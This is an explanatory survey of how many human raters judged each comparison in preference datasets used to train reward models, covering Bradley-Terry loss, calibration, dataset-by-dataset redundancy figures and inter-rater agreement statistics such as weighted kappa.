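# Annotation Redundancy in Human Preference Datasets for Reward Models

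## Preference labels, reward models and repeated judgment

Annotation redundancy means asking more than one person to judge the same item in a dataset. In datasets used to train language models, each item is a comparison in which a rater sees a prompt with two candidate responses and says which is better. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts what people prefer. Some datasets have one judgment per comparison, while others have three, five or more.

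The datasets are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the method in stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally adjust the language model (at this point called the policy) so that its responses receive higher scores. The method uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

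### From a prompt to a training example

Liu and colleagues use a record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is only the name Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4's gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. The resulting training example consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

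Turning annotators' judgments into training labels discards much of the information in them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, picked one of two responses at each turn, and could indicate how strong their preference was. The team dropped comparisons with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this reduction to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. In single-labeled data (one judgment per comparison), a choice that nearly everyone would make can therefore get the same label as one that would divide annotators.

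In the standard statistical interpretation of a preference label, some share of the whole population would prefer response A, and one annotator's judgment is a random draw from that population, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes it. If the share is 75%, a single judgment has a 75% chance of favoring A and a 25% chance of favoring B. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this interpretation assumes that the share is stable, and considers shifts in the raters' own state as an alternative explanation of the labels.

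### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, nearly everyone uses a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

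The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.6, the difference is 1.1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 75%. Scores of 101.7 and 100.6 would give the same result, so a single score has no meaning as a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point to explain why Bradley-Terry scores need further work before they can serve as measures of confidence.

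Training minimizes the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if B. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, and the loss has no upper limit.

Much of the debate about redundancy depends on where the log loss is smallest. If a share q of raters prefers A and the model predicts p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. With q at 75%, the best score difference is log 3, or about 1.1. So in principle, minimizing the loss moves the model toward the population's split, even if each comparison has only one label. Fitting a single comparison with one label would push the score difference toward infinity. The rest of the data prevents this because the model has to fit many similar comparisons at once, and on some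 of them the raters went the other way. Repeated judgments of one comparison supply some of the information that single-labeled data gets from this pooling across comparisons.

### Counting judgments

Three quantities describe the size of a preference dataset: the number of comparisons, n; the number of annotators who independently judge each comparison, k; and the total number of judgments, n × k, which is what the developer pays for. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a study of language models that act as judges, uses two training sets with the same total, one with 5,000 prompts and 10 annotations each, the other with 50,000 prompts and one annotation each. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, supplied the labels, and the two sets were used with different training methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of redundancy. k can also vary within a dataset. In *Fine-Tuning Language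 Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers to estimate agreement.

Several common practices produce many labels without raising k. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each labeler to rank between four and nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but one person produced them all, so each pair still has k = 1. The pairs are also strongly correlated. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

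The same labelers rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. These ratings and answers describe one person's view in more detail but don't show whether a second person would share it.

A reviewer who checks a finished label has already seen the first annotator's verdict, so the review is not an independent judgment. Reviewers also tend to step in only when something looks wrong. Review can catch careless mistakes, but the dataset still has only one label per comparison and no record of how opinions differ.

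### Accuracy and calibration

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the rater's preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. No model can reach 100% here, because raters disagree. If 75% of people prefer response A, a model that always picks A is still wrong on a quarter of individual judgments.

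Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weather forecast, which is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a reward model is calibrated, raters should choose response A in about 75% of the comparisons where the model gives A a 75% chance. Bai and colleagues checked this by plotting accuracy against score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

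The two usual measures of calibration are expected calibration error and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins and is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over all comparisons.

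The table compares four models on a hypothetical set of 100 held-out comparisons, each judged once. In each comparison, the models favor the same response but assign it different probabilities. Raters chose the favored response in 45 of 60 comparisons (75%) and in 24 of the other 40 (60%).

| Probability on the 60 | Probability on the 40 | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
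| 0.75 | 0.60 | 69% | 0.00 | 0.209 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 69% | 0.00 | 0.214 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.222 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 69% | 0.30 | 0.304 |

The model that predicts 0.90 and 0.60 is off by 0.15 on 60% of the comparisons and exact on the rest, so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The model that predicts 0.99 throughout is as accurate as the others but very badly calibrated. The model that predicts 0.69 throughout has no calibration error, although it assigns the same probability to the clearer comparisons and the more contested ones. The Brier score penalizes it slightly for that, which is one reason to report both measures. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports both, using ten bins for the calibration error.

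Preference datasets often store the preferred response in a fixed position, so the recorded outcome is always the same. To avoid this problem, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, adds a second copy of every comparison with the order and label reversed. It reports calibration errors below 0.1, with smaller models slightly overconfident on the comparisons where they were most certain.

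In practice, more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, and found that it correlated strongly but imperfectly with the leaderboard score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, where a small error can ruin an answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that across three models on the original RewardBench, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% to 91% while calibration error fell from 27% to 11% to 5%. Benchmarks like these treat one answer as correct, so the confidence of a model that does well on them tracks correctness but may not track how people split between the answers.

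Even with human verdicts, binning comparisons by predicted probability can hide a model's errors on individual comparisons. Suppose a model predicts 75% on two groups of comparisons of equal size. In one group everyone prefers the favored response, and in the other people split evenly. With one judgment per comparison, the bin shows a frequency of about 75% and the model looks calibrated, yet its prediction is wrong for every comparison. Collecting several judgments on each comparison would expose these errors. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, under which predictions should match the fraction of annotators who prefer each response.

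### Why the size of a score difference matters

Picking the best of several finished responses requires only the reward model's ranking, but policy training also depends on the sizes of the reward differences. Ziegler and colleagues maximized the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original language model. Under that objective, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(reward difference/β). With β = 0.5, a difference of 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% preference, multiplies the odds by about 9. If an overconfident model gives 2.2 instead, which corresponds to 90%, the factor is about 81. Developers can offset a uniform exaggeration by raising β, but this doesn't work if the model exaggerates contested preferences and gets clear ones right.

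The differences between a reward model's scores can also be too small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy training is slow when a reward model barely separates the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them accurately. They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model instead of human preferences as the ground truth. One of their reward models ranked every pair correctly, but they had deliberately shrunk the differences between its scores. The policy improved more slowly with it than with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. The less accurate models kept this advantage for a limited amount of training, but in longer runs the true reward under them leveled off sooner and could fall.

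Calibration let Bai and colleagues translate a gain in reward into how often people would prefer the new policy. They trusted this translation only within the range of scores they had checked, and found serious failures when training pushed the scores much higher.

### What repeated judgments add and what they displace

More judgments on the same comparison give a better estimate of how people divide on it, but the improvement is slow. If 75% of people prefer one response, the typical error of the observed share is 43 percentage points with one judgment, 19 with five and 14 with ten. Halpern and colleagues include this sampling error in their analysis as a term that even a perfectly calibrated model cannot remove.

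Collecting k judgments per comparison means a fixed budget covers fewer comparisons. A budget of 50,000 judgments covers 50,000 comparisons at k = 1 and 10,000 at k = 5. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of dataset size, and they said they were betting on diverse data over a smaller, more carefully validated set. Counting judgments may overstate the loss somewhat, because their crowdworkers had to write a message before comparing responses, whereas a second rater would only have to read the conversation and choose. But the choice still matters because preference data is expensive. Lambert's textbook puts a small contract at around $500,000.

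A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much extra judgments on the same comparison improve the reward model's accuracy and calibration, and whether spending the same money on new comparisons would improve them more.

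## How many people judged each comparison in published datasets

The largest preference datasets have either one judgment per comparison or no published count. Developers who collected more often did so only for a test set or a small subset used to check their labelers. A few public datasets, most of them from 2024 and 2025, have at least three judgments on nearly every comparison. The largest of these has about 40,000 comparisons, whereas *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports more than 1.4 million.

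### Single judgments with a repeated subset

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to pick the best of four texts, which yields more information per prompt read than a choice between two. The team used 5,000 of these labels for its main results on writing style and up to 60,000 for summarization. These counts include the repeated labels on the 5% of queries that went to five labelers. If that rate held throughout, every 100 queries produced 120 labels, so 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 queries, and about a fifth of the labels came from queries with five labelers.

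Scale also collected repeated judgments that did not go into the training data. A few trusted labelers answered a large set of queries, and those on which several labelers agreed became test questions for freelance workers. Ziegler and colleagues left the labels from this process out of their counts and noted that in a short project they could easily outnumber the labels used for training. They also doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the problems with an ambiguous task. Where possible, they preferred to change the task, for example by asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary.

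For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the team used to compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, then rated on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

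The team knew that repeated judgments gave more reliable labels. The most common verdict among three labelers matched the researchers' verdict 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput".

Some comparisons in this dataset have many judgments. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two with 22 votes each, one split 11 to 11 and the other unanimous. After Gooding and Mansoor dropped every comparison with only one annotator, enough remained for training sets of 2,000 comparisons and a separate test set of 1,267.

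A shared pool like this concentrates many judgments on few comparisons. If 15% of all judgments go to comparisons with ten judgments each, and every other comparison has one, the shared comparisons make up less than 2% of the dataset. They are enough to estimate how often labelers agree overall, but they give no direct evidence of how people would divide on a typical comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* needed at least two judgments per comparison for its experiments, so it could use only a small part of one of its four source datasets, in which most comparisons had a single labeler.

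Most of the comparisons collected for InstructGPT were labeled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons", according to the discussion of limitations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The paper adds that repeated labels could have helped identify areas where contractors disagree, and where a single model is therefore unlikely to suit all of them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses, and the reward model's training set has about 33,000 prompts. With one ranking of four to nine responses per prompt, the set contains roughly 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

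### Raters who judge their own conversations

In many of the larger datasets, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) this way, during crowdworkers' chats with the models. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

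Anthropic's dataset has about 162,000 comparisons in three batches: 86,000 of responses from an early model, 54,000 of responses that a reward model selected from a larger number of candidates, and 22,000 of responses from models that the team retrained roughly every week. The paper gives no figure for how many people judged each comparison, but the procedure produces one judgment per comparison. Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 comparisons from the test set themselves to measure their agreement with the crowdworkers.

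A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, all judged by the same person. The team found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. With one judgment per comparison, it is hard to tell whether a pattern in the labels reflects what people generally prefer or the habits of a few prolific workers. The team could have distinguished these explanations if several workers had judged the same comparisons.

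Meta's annotators also wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model, rating their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta chose this binary format mainly to collect the widest range of prompts. The *Llama 2* paper doesn't report how many people judged each comparison. It does mention that annotators agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different, which implies that at least some comparisons had more than one judgment.

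Chatbot Arena is a public website where users talk to two models at once and vote for the one they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that more than 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. The votes covered more than 50 models, with an average of 8,000 votes per model. The site collects extra votes on pairs of models with similar performance, because their order is less certain.

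Arena therefore has many votes on each pair of models but only one on each pair of responses. Suppose model X wins 60% of its votes against model Y. Users might split 60–40 on every prompt, or they might all prefer X's answer on 60% of the prompts and Y's on the rest. A developer training a reward model would want to know which is true, but the leaderboard would look the same in both cases, and one vote per conversation can't show the difference. PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, has the same limitation because its participants rated the responses in their own conversations.

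The total number of annotators on a dataset is a poor guide to how many people judged each comparison. For instance, 17 students and professionals annotated *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of preferences between Indonesian texts. Based on that total alone, anywhere from one to all 17 of them could have judged each comparison.

### Rankings by volunteers and votes from online forums

OpenAssistant has several judgments of the same responses. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and evaluated its conversations in 35 languages (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). They wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies. Several people could reply to the same message, so each conversation branched into a tree, and 10,968 trees were complete at release. Other volunteers then ranked two or more replies to the same message by preference.

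Each reply's released rank combines the rankings of several annotators. Kilcher and colleagues merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that starts from the most decisive pairwise results and discards any others that would contradict them. The merged ranking shows which reply came first but not whether it won narrowly.

The dataset also has 461,292 quality ratings on 161,443 messages, or nearly three per message. This average can't be used as k, because volunteers rated messages on several scales, such as humor and creativity, and could add ratings to any message they chose. A small number of volunteers also contributed a large share of the data.

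Some developers get preference data from votes on internet forums, without hiring anyone. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use data on human values, Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as the preference signal. *Llama 2* lists more than a million Stack Exchange comparisons among its training data.

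Even dozens of votes on a popular answer are not repeated judgments of a comparison, because a voter may have read only one of the two answers. Voters can also see how others have voted, so their votes aren't independent.

### The HelpSteer series

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have released a series of datasets that moved from one annotator per item to several. The earliest, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), began with 10,459 prompts and four responses to each, generated by one of NVIDIA's own models. About 200 annotators in the United States, one per response, scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer* used separate ratings because they scale better than comparisons. Four responses need four ratings or six pairwise comparisons, while eight need eight ratings or 28 comparisons. After filtering, the dataset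 had 37,120 rated responses.

Each response in HelpSteer has ratings from one annotator. A comparison built from these ratings may therefore combine one person's score for response A with another person's score for response B, so perhaps nobody compared the two. At least two reviewers checked each annotation, but reviewing a finished label doesn't add an independent judgment.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) assigned at least three annotators to each response. Early experiments had suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. If the three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average. If every response had either three or five annotators, about 20% needed the extra two.

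HelpSteer2 also showed annotators two responses per prompt instead of four, to reduce mental effort, and had them rate the two consecutively so that the scores would be comparable. The workforce grew from about 200 annotators to about 1,000. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 responses, a little over half as many responses as HelpSteer. With three retained sets of ratings per response, it has about 64,000 sets, compared with 37,120 in HelpSteer.

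Under this rule, k depends on how much people disagree. This is a sensible way to spend money for settling disputed cases, but it complicates later analysis. Pooling all the judgments as separate training examples would give a contested response five votes and a clear one three. Wang and colleagues avoided this imbalance by keeping only the three annotations that agreed most closely, which also removed some dissenting views.

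Annotators compared the HelpSteer2 responses directly while rating them, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) later published these comparisons. Scale AI sent each pair to three to five annotators, who chose whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid. They also wrote a justification for each choice.

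Some annotators skipped the task or rejected both responses, which left fewer than 10% of the pairs with fewer than three usable judgments. The team averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair and rounded the result. After it removed pairs with a wide spread of judgments or an average of zero, 7,118 pairs remained.

The direct comparisons also show preferences that the ratings miss. The annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

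*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five independent annotators. About 46% are general tasks, and the rest cover science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science and engineering tasks, software work experience for the programming tasks, and fluency in the language for the multilingual tasks. They could search the internet but not use language models.

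More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The dataset retains three judgments per comparison, an average of at most about 19 per annotator. It therefore reflects a wide range of people but contains little evidence about any one person's preferences.

### MultiPref and the release of individual judgments

MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, has four judgments on every comparison. Two come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset has 10,461 comparisons based on 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer a response. The 227 annotators chose the better response or declared a tie, and said whether their choice was significantly or slightly better. They also compared the responses separately for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

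Four judgments per comparison, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, are enough to distinguish a unanimous comparison from a divided one, but they give only a rough vote share. Without ties, the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% across all four judges, and 0%, 50% or 100% within each pair. The design is therefore better suited to measuring how experts and crowdworkers differ across many comparisons than on any particular one.

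For training, *ResponseRank* drew one of MultiPref's four judgments at random for each comparison, to imitate how developers typically collect preference data. For testing, it used MultiPref's majority label. Researchers can thus construct a single-labeled dataset from one with repeated judgments and compare the two on the same prompts. Adding repeated judgments to a single-labeled dataset requires going back to human raters.

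Studying why annotators disagree requires their individual judgments, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used for both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, compared with 10,681 in the original dataset. The difference roughly matches the 10% of samples that NVIDIA's team had removed because annotators disagreed too widely. Those samples are among the most useful for studying disagreement.

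Researchers can learn more when they know who gave each judgment. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) grouped MultiPref's 41,844 judgments by annotator and tested how well each person's overall preference followed from their own verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It then repeated the test with the average verdicts of the other three people who judged the same comparison. Only 80 annotators had judged enough comparisons to be included.

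### Repeated judgments in test sets

Several teams that trained on one judgment per comparison collected more than one for evaluation. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their finished models, they had three people judge the outputs for each of 1,024 prompts and used the majority choice. For the original HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues had 12 volunteers rank three models' responses to 80 prompts, with three volunteers for each prompt. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, has four judgments on each comparison in the set used to measure agreement with people. The 16 annotators were hired from 50 candidates who took a qualification test with easy comparisons.

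Judging each comparison several times is more valuable in a test set than in a training set because it raises the score that an ideal model can reach. If 75% of people prefer the model's choice in every comparison, its expected accuracy is 75% when one person judges each comparison, 84% when the label is the majority vote of three people, and 90% when it is the majority vote of five. Test sets are also small, so a few extra judgments per comparison cost little in total.

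*MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognizing emotions, includes a task in which a model predicts which of two descriptions of a video people prefer. The organizers provide 574 training and validation samples with majority labels and 2,096 with one annotator each. For the test set, three of five hired annotators, chosen at random, judged each of 1,000 samples. The organizers kept only the 380 or so samples on which the annotators reached a consensus, so they collected nearly eight judgments for each one they kept.

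### The datasets side by side

Where annotators rated responses instead of comparing them, k in the table counts the independent ratings of each response.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Who judged | k | Verdict | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Up to 60,000 labels per task | Scale AI labelers | 1; 5 on 5% of queries | Best of four | Some individual labels public |
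| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Usually 1; 22 on some | 9-point confidence scale | Individual judgments |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors | Mostly 1 | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Not public |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers, on their own conversations | Not stated; 1 by design | Choice with strength, reduced to binary | Single verdicts |
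| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators, on their own prompts | Not stated | Choice with four degrees | Not public |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 10,968 complete conversation trees | Volunteers | Several | Ranking of two or more replies | Merged ranking |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | 37,120 responses | About 200 annotators | 1 | 0–4 on five attributes | Single ratings |
| *Chatbot Arena* | 2024 | About 240,000 votes | Over 90,000 users, on their own conversations | 1 | Preferred model | Single votes |
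| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 annotators | 3 or 5 (average 3.41) | 0–4 on five attributes | Aggregates; individual ratings later |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 7,118 pairs | Scale AI annotators | 3 to 5 | Six grades, no tie | Average of three verdicts |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 comparisons | 227 experts and crowdworkers | 4 | Two strengths, or a tie | Individual judgments and majority label |
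| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 annotators | 3 to 5 | Six grades, no tie | Average of three verdicts |
| *MER 2026* | 2026 | 574 and 2,096 samples | Human annotators | Several on the 574; 1 on the 2,096 | Preferred description | Majority labels; single verdicts |

Dataset sizes are not always comparable because researchers count different things. Bai and colleagues' batches add up to 162,000 comparisons, while *Llama 2* lists 166,353 for the same dataset. The HelpSteer paper lists 337,700 conversations for it, apparently because it counts the two responses in each comparison separately. HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 pairs in its own paper but 9,125 in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, whose count includes pairs with an average preference of zero.

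Most comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' data have one judgment, but published descriptions of this dataset are the most confusing. Stiennon and colleagues describe its 64,832 items as comparisons, whereas Gooding and Mansoor call them judgments. *Llama 2* counts 176,625 comparisons, perhaps because the public release also includes Stiennon and colleagues' evaluation data. Dividing the larger count by the smaller would wrongly suggest 2.7 judgments per comparison.

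Many commercial models have no published information on how many people judged each comparison. Wang and colleagues complain in the HelpSteer2 paper that most leading models, both proprietary and open, come without details of their preference data. They cite Llama 3, for which Meta reported using 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modeling but little else. Some of these undisclosed datasets might include repeated judgments, so we can't assume that every undisclosed k is 1.

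In other datasets, machines made some or all of the judgments. Wang and colleagues list UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 judged the responses, and Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine existing datasets with human or machine labels. A developer who trains on such a combination may be using some comparisons that three people judged and others that no person judged.

Even the datasets with the most judgments per comparison have a modest number of judgments in total. HelpSteer3-Preference has three retained judgments per comparison, or about 121,000 overall. HH-RLHF has more in total, with only one judgment per comparison but four times as many comparisons.

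## How agreement between raters is measured, and the figures reported

Researchers can estimate rater agreement from any dataset in which some comparisons have at least two judgments. Published figures for preference data range from 38% to about 95%, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance. Much of this variation comes from differences in the question asked, the people compared and the judgments left out, so a figure means little without those details.

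### Raw agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. In a hypothetical example, two raters judge the same 100 comparisons and can answer that A is better, B is better, or A and B are tied.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 36 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| Rater 1: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
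| Rater 1: B | 6 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

They gave the same verdict on 36 + 4 + 16 = 56 comparisons, so raw agreement is 56%.

Two people who never read the responses would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Each rater chose A 50% of the time, a tie 20% and B 30%, so P_e = 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38. Kappa is then 0.18 / 0.62, or 0.29. A value of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

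Plain kappa treats a disagreement between A and a tie as just as serious as one between A and B. Weighted kappa puts the verdicts in order and gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the distance between them. In the quadratic version, the cost is the square of the number of steps. Being one step apart costs 1, two steps cost 4, and the opposite ends of a five-grade scale cost 16. Then

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e,

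where D_o is the average cost observed and D_e is the average cost expected by chance. In the example, the raters were one step apart on 32 comparisons and two steps apart on 12, so D_o = (32 × 1 + 12 × 4) / 100 = 0.80. Random verdicts in the same proportions would be one step apart 32% of the time and two steps apart 30% of the time, so D_e = 0.32 + 1.20 = 1.52. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.80 / 1.52, or 0.47.

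When two raters use the verdicts in the same proportions, as they do here, quadratic-weighted kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their numbered verdicts. Small disagreements therefore lower it less than large ones. If the scale has only two verdicts, every disagreement has the same weight, so weighted and unweighted kappa are equal.

Cohen's kappa was designed for two raters who judge the same items, which seldom happens in a large preference dataset. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha allow for more raters. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues still chose Cohen's kappa because few of their roughly 1,000 annotators had judged the same set of responses. They used quadratic weights because a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 matters far more than one between 0 and 1.

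### Why figures from different scales cannot be ranked

Raters who guess agree about 50% of the time with two options and about 25% with four. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way choices, both for the sentiment of a text and for summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers on the later summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of two-way choices. If guesses are spread evenly over the options, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47 for the four-way choices and 0.46 for the two-way ones. The tasks still aren't equivalent, since any of the other three texts in a four-way choice may be nearly as good as the best one.

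On a scale with many grades, raw agreement can be low even when raters' judgments are almost identical. If two raters use all seven points of a scale equally often, give the same grade 43% of the time, and otherwise differ by one grade, their weighted kappa is 0.93. On a two-way choice, 43% raw agreement would be below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The way ties are handled can change an agreement figure even when the raters are the same. In the worked example, both raters picked a preferred response in 64 of the 100 comparisons, and they agreed on 52 of those. Dropping the other 36 comparisons raises raw agreement from 56% to 81% and plain kappa from 0.29 to 0.58. Not offering a tie option has a different effect, because indifferent raters have to guess and their guesses often conflict.

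Preference studies have handled ties and weak preferences in different ways. When Stiennon and colleagues compared labelers with researchers, they excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues had already removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences from their dataset, while MultiPref keeps ties as verdicts.

Kappa also depends on how much the items differ. In the first round of HelpSteer2 annotation, weighted kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.472 for correctness but only 0.169 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the finished dataset. If most scores are 3 or 4, raters can be close on every response and still do little better than chance. A low kappa may therefore reflect similar responses rather than careless raters. For the same reason, raters comparing two responses should agree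 more when one comes from a much stronger model than when both come from the same model.

### Agreement on which response is better

Ziegler and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that they agreed with Scale AI's paid labelers on only 38% of the sentiment choices and 46% of the summary choices. A table in the same paper gives those two figures for agreement between labelers, and lists agreement between an author and a labeler as 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries. Under either reading, agreement involving labelers was much closer to the 25% expected by chance than agreement among the authors was.

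Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers used a shortcut to judge a summary's accuracy, checking whether it copied sentences from the original. Raters who share such a shortcut can agree with each other while judging something other than what the researchers intended, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the labels are good.

Stiennon and colleagues responded to this experience by working more closely with labelers. New labelers judged a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

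The resulting figures are easy to mix up because 72% and 77% each appear twice with different meanings:

- Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data.
- The figures given earlier for a single labeler (72%) and for the most common verdict of three (77%) measure agreement with the researchers, on a subset of that data with enough shared comparisons.
- On comparisons between summaries from one baseline model, single labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

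The rise from 72% to 77% shows that the combined verdict matches the researchers' preferences better, although Gooding and Mansoor describe it as an improvement in agreement between annotators. It is evidence that combining judgments removes some noise, but only if one accepts the researchers' preferences as the standard.

In the third result, labelers matched researchers more often than researchers matched each other, but the difference is within the margin of error. The standard error for the researchers' 73% agreement with each other is 4 percentage points.

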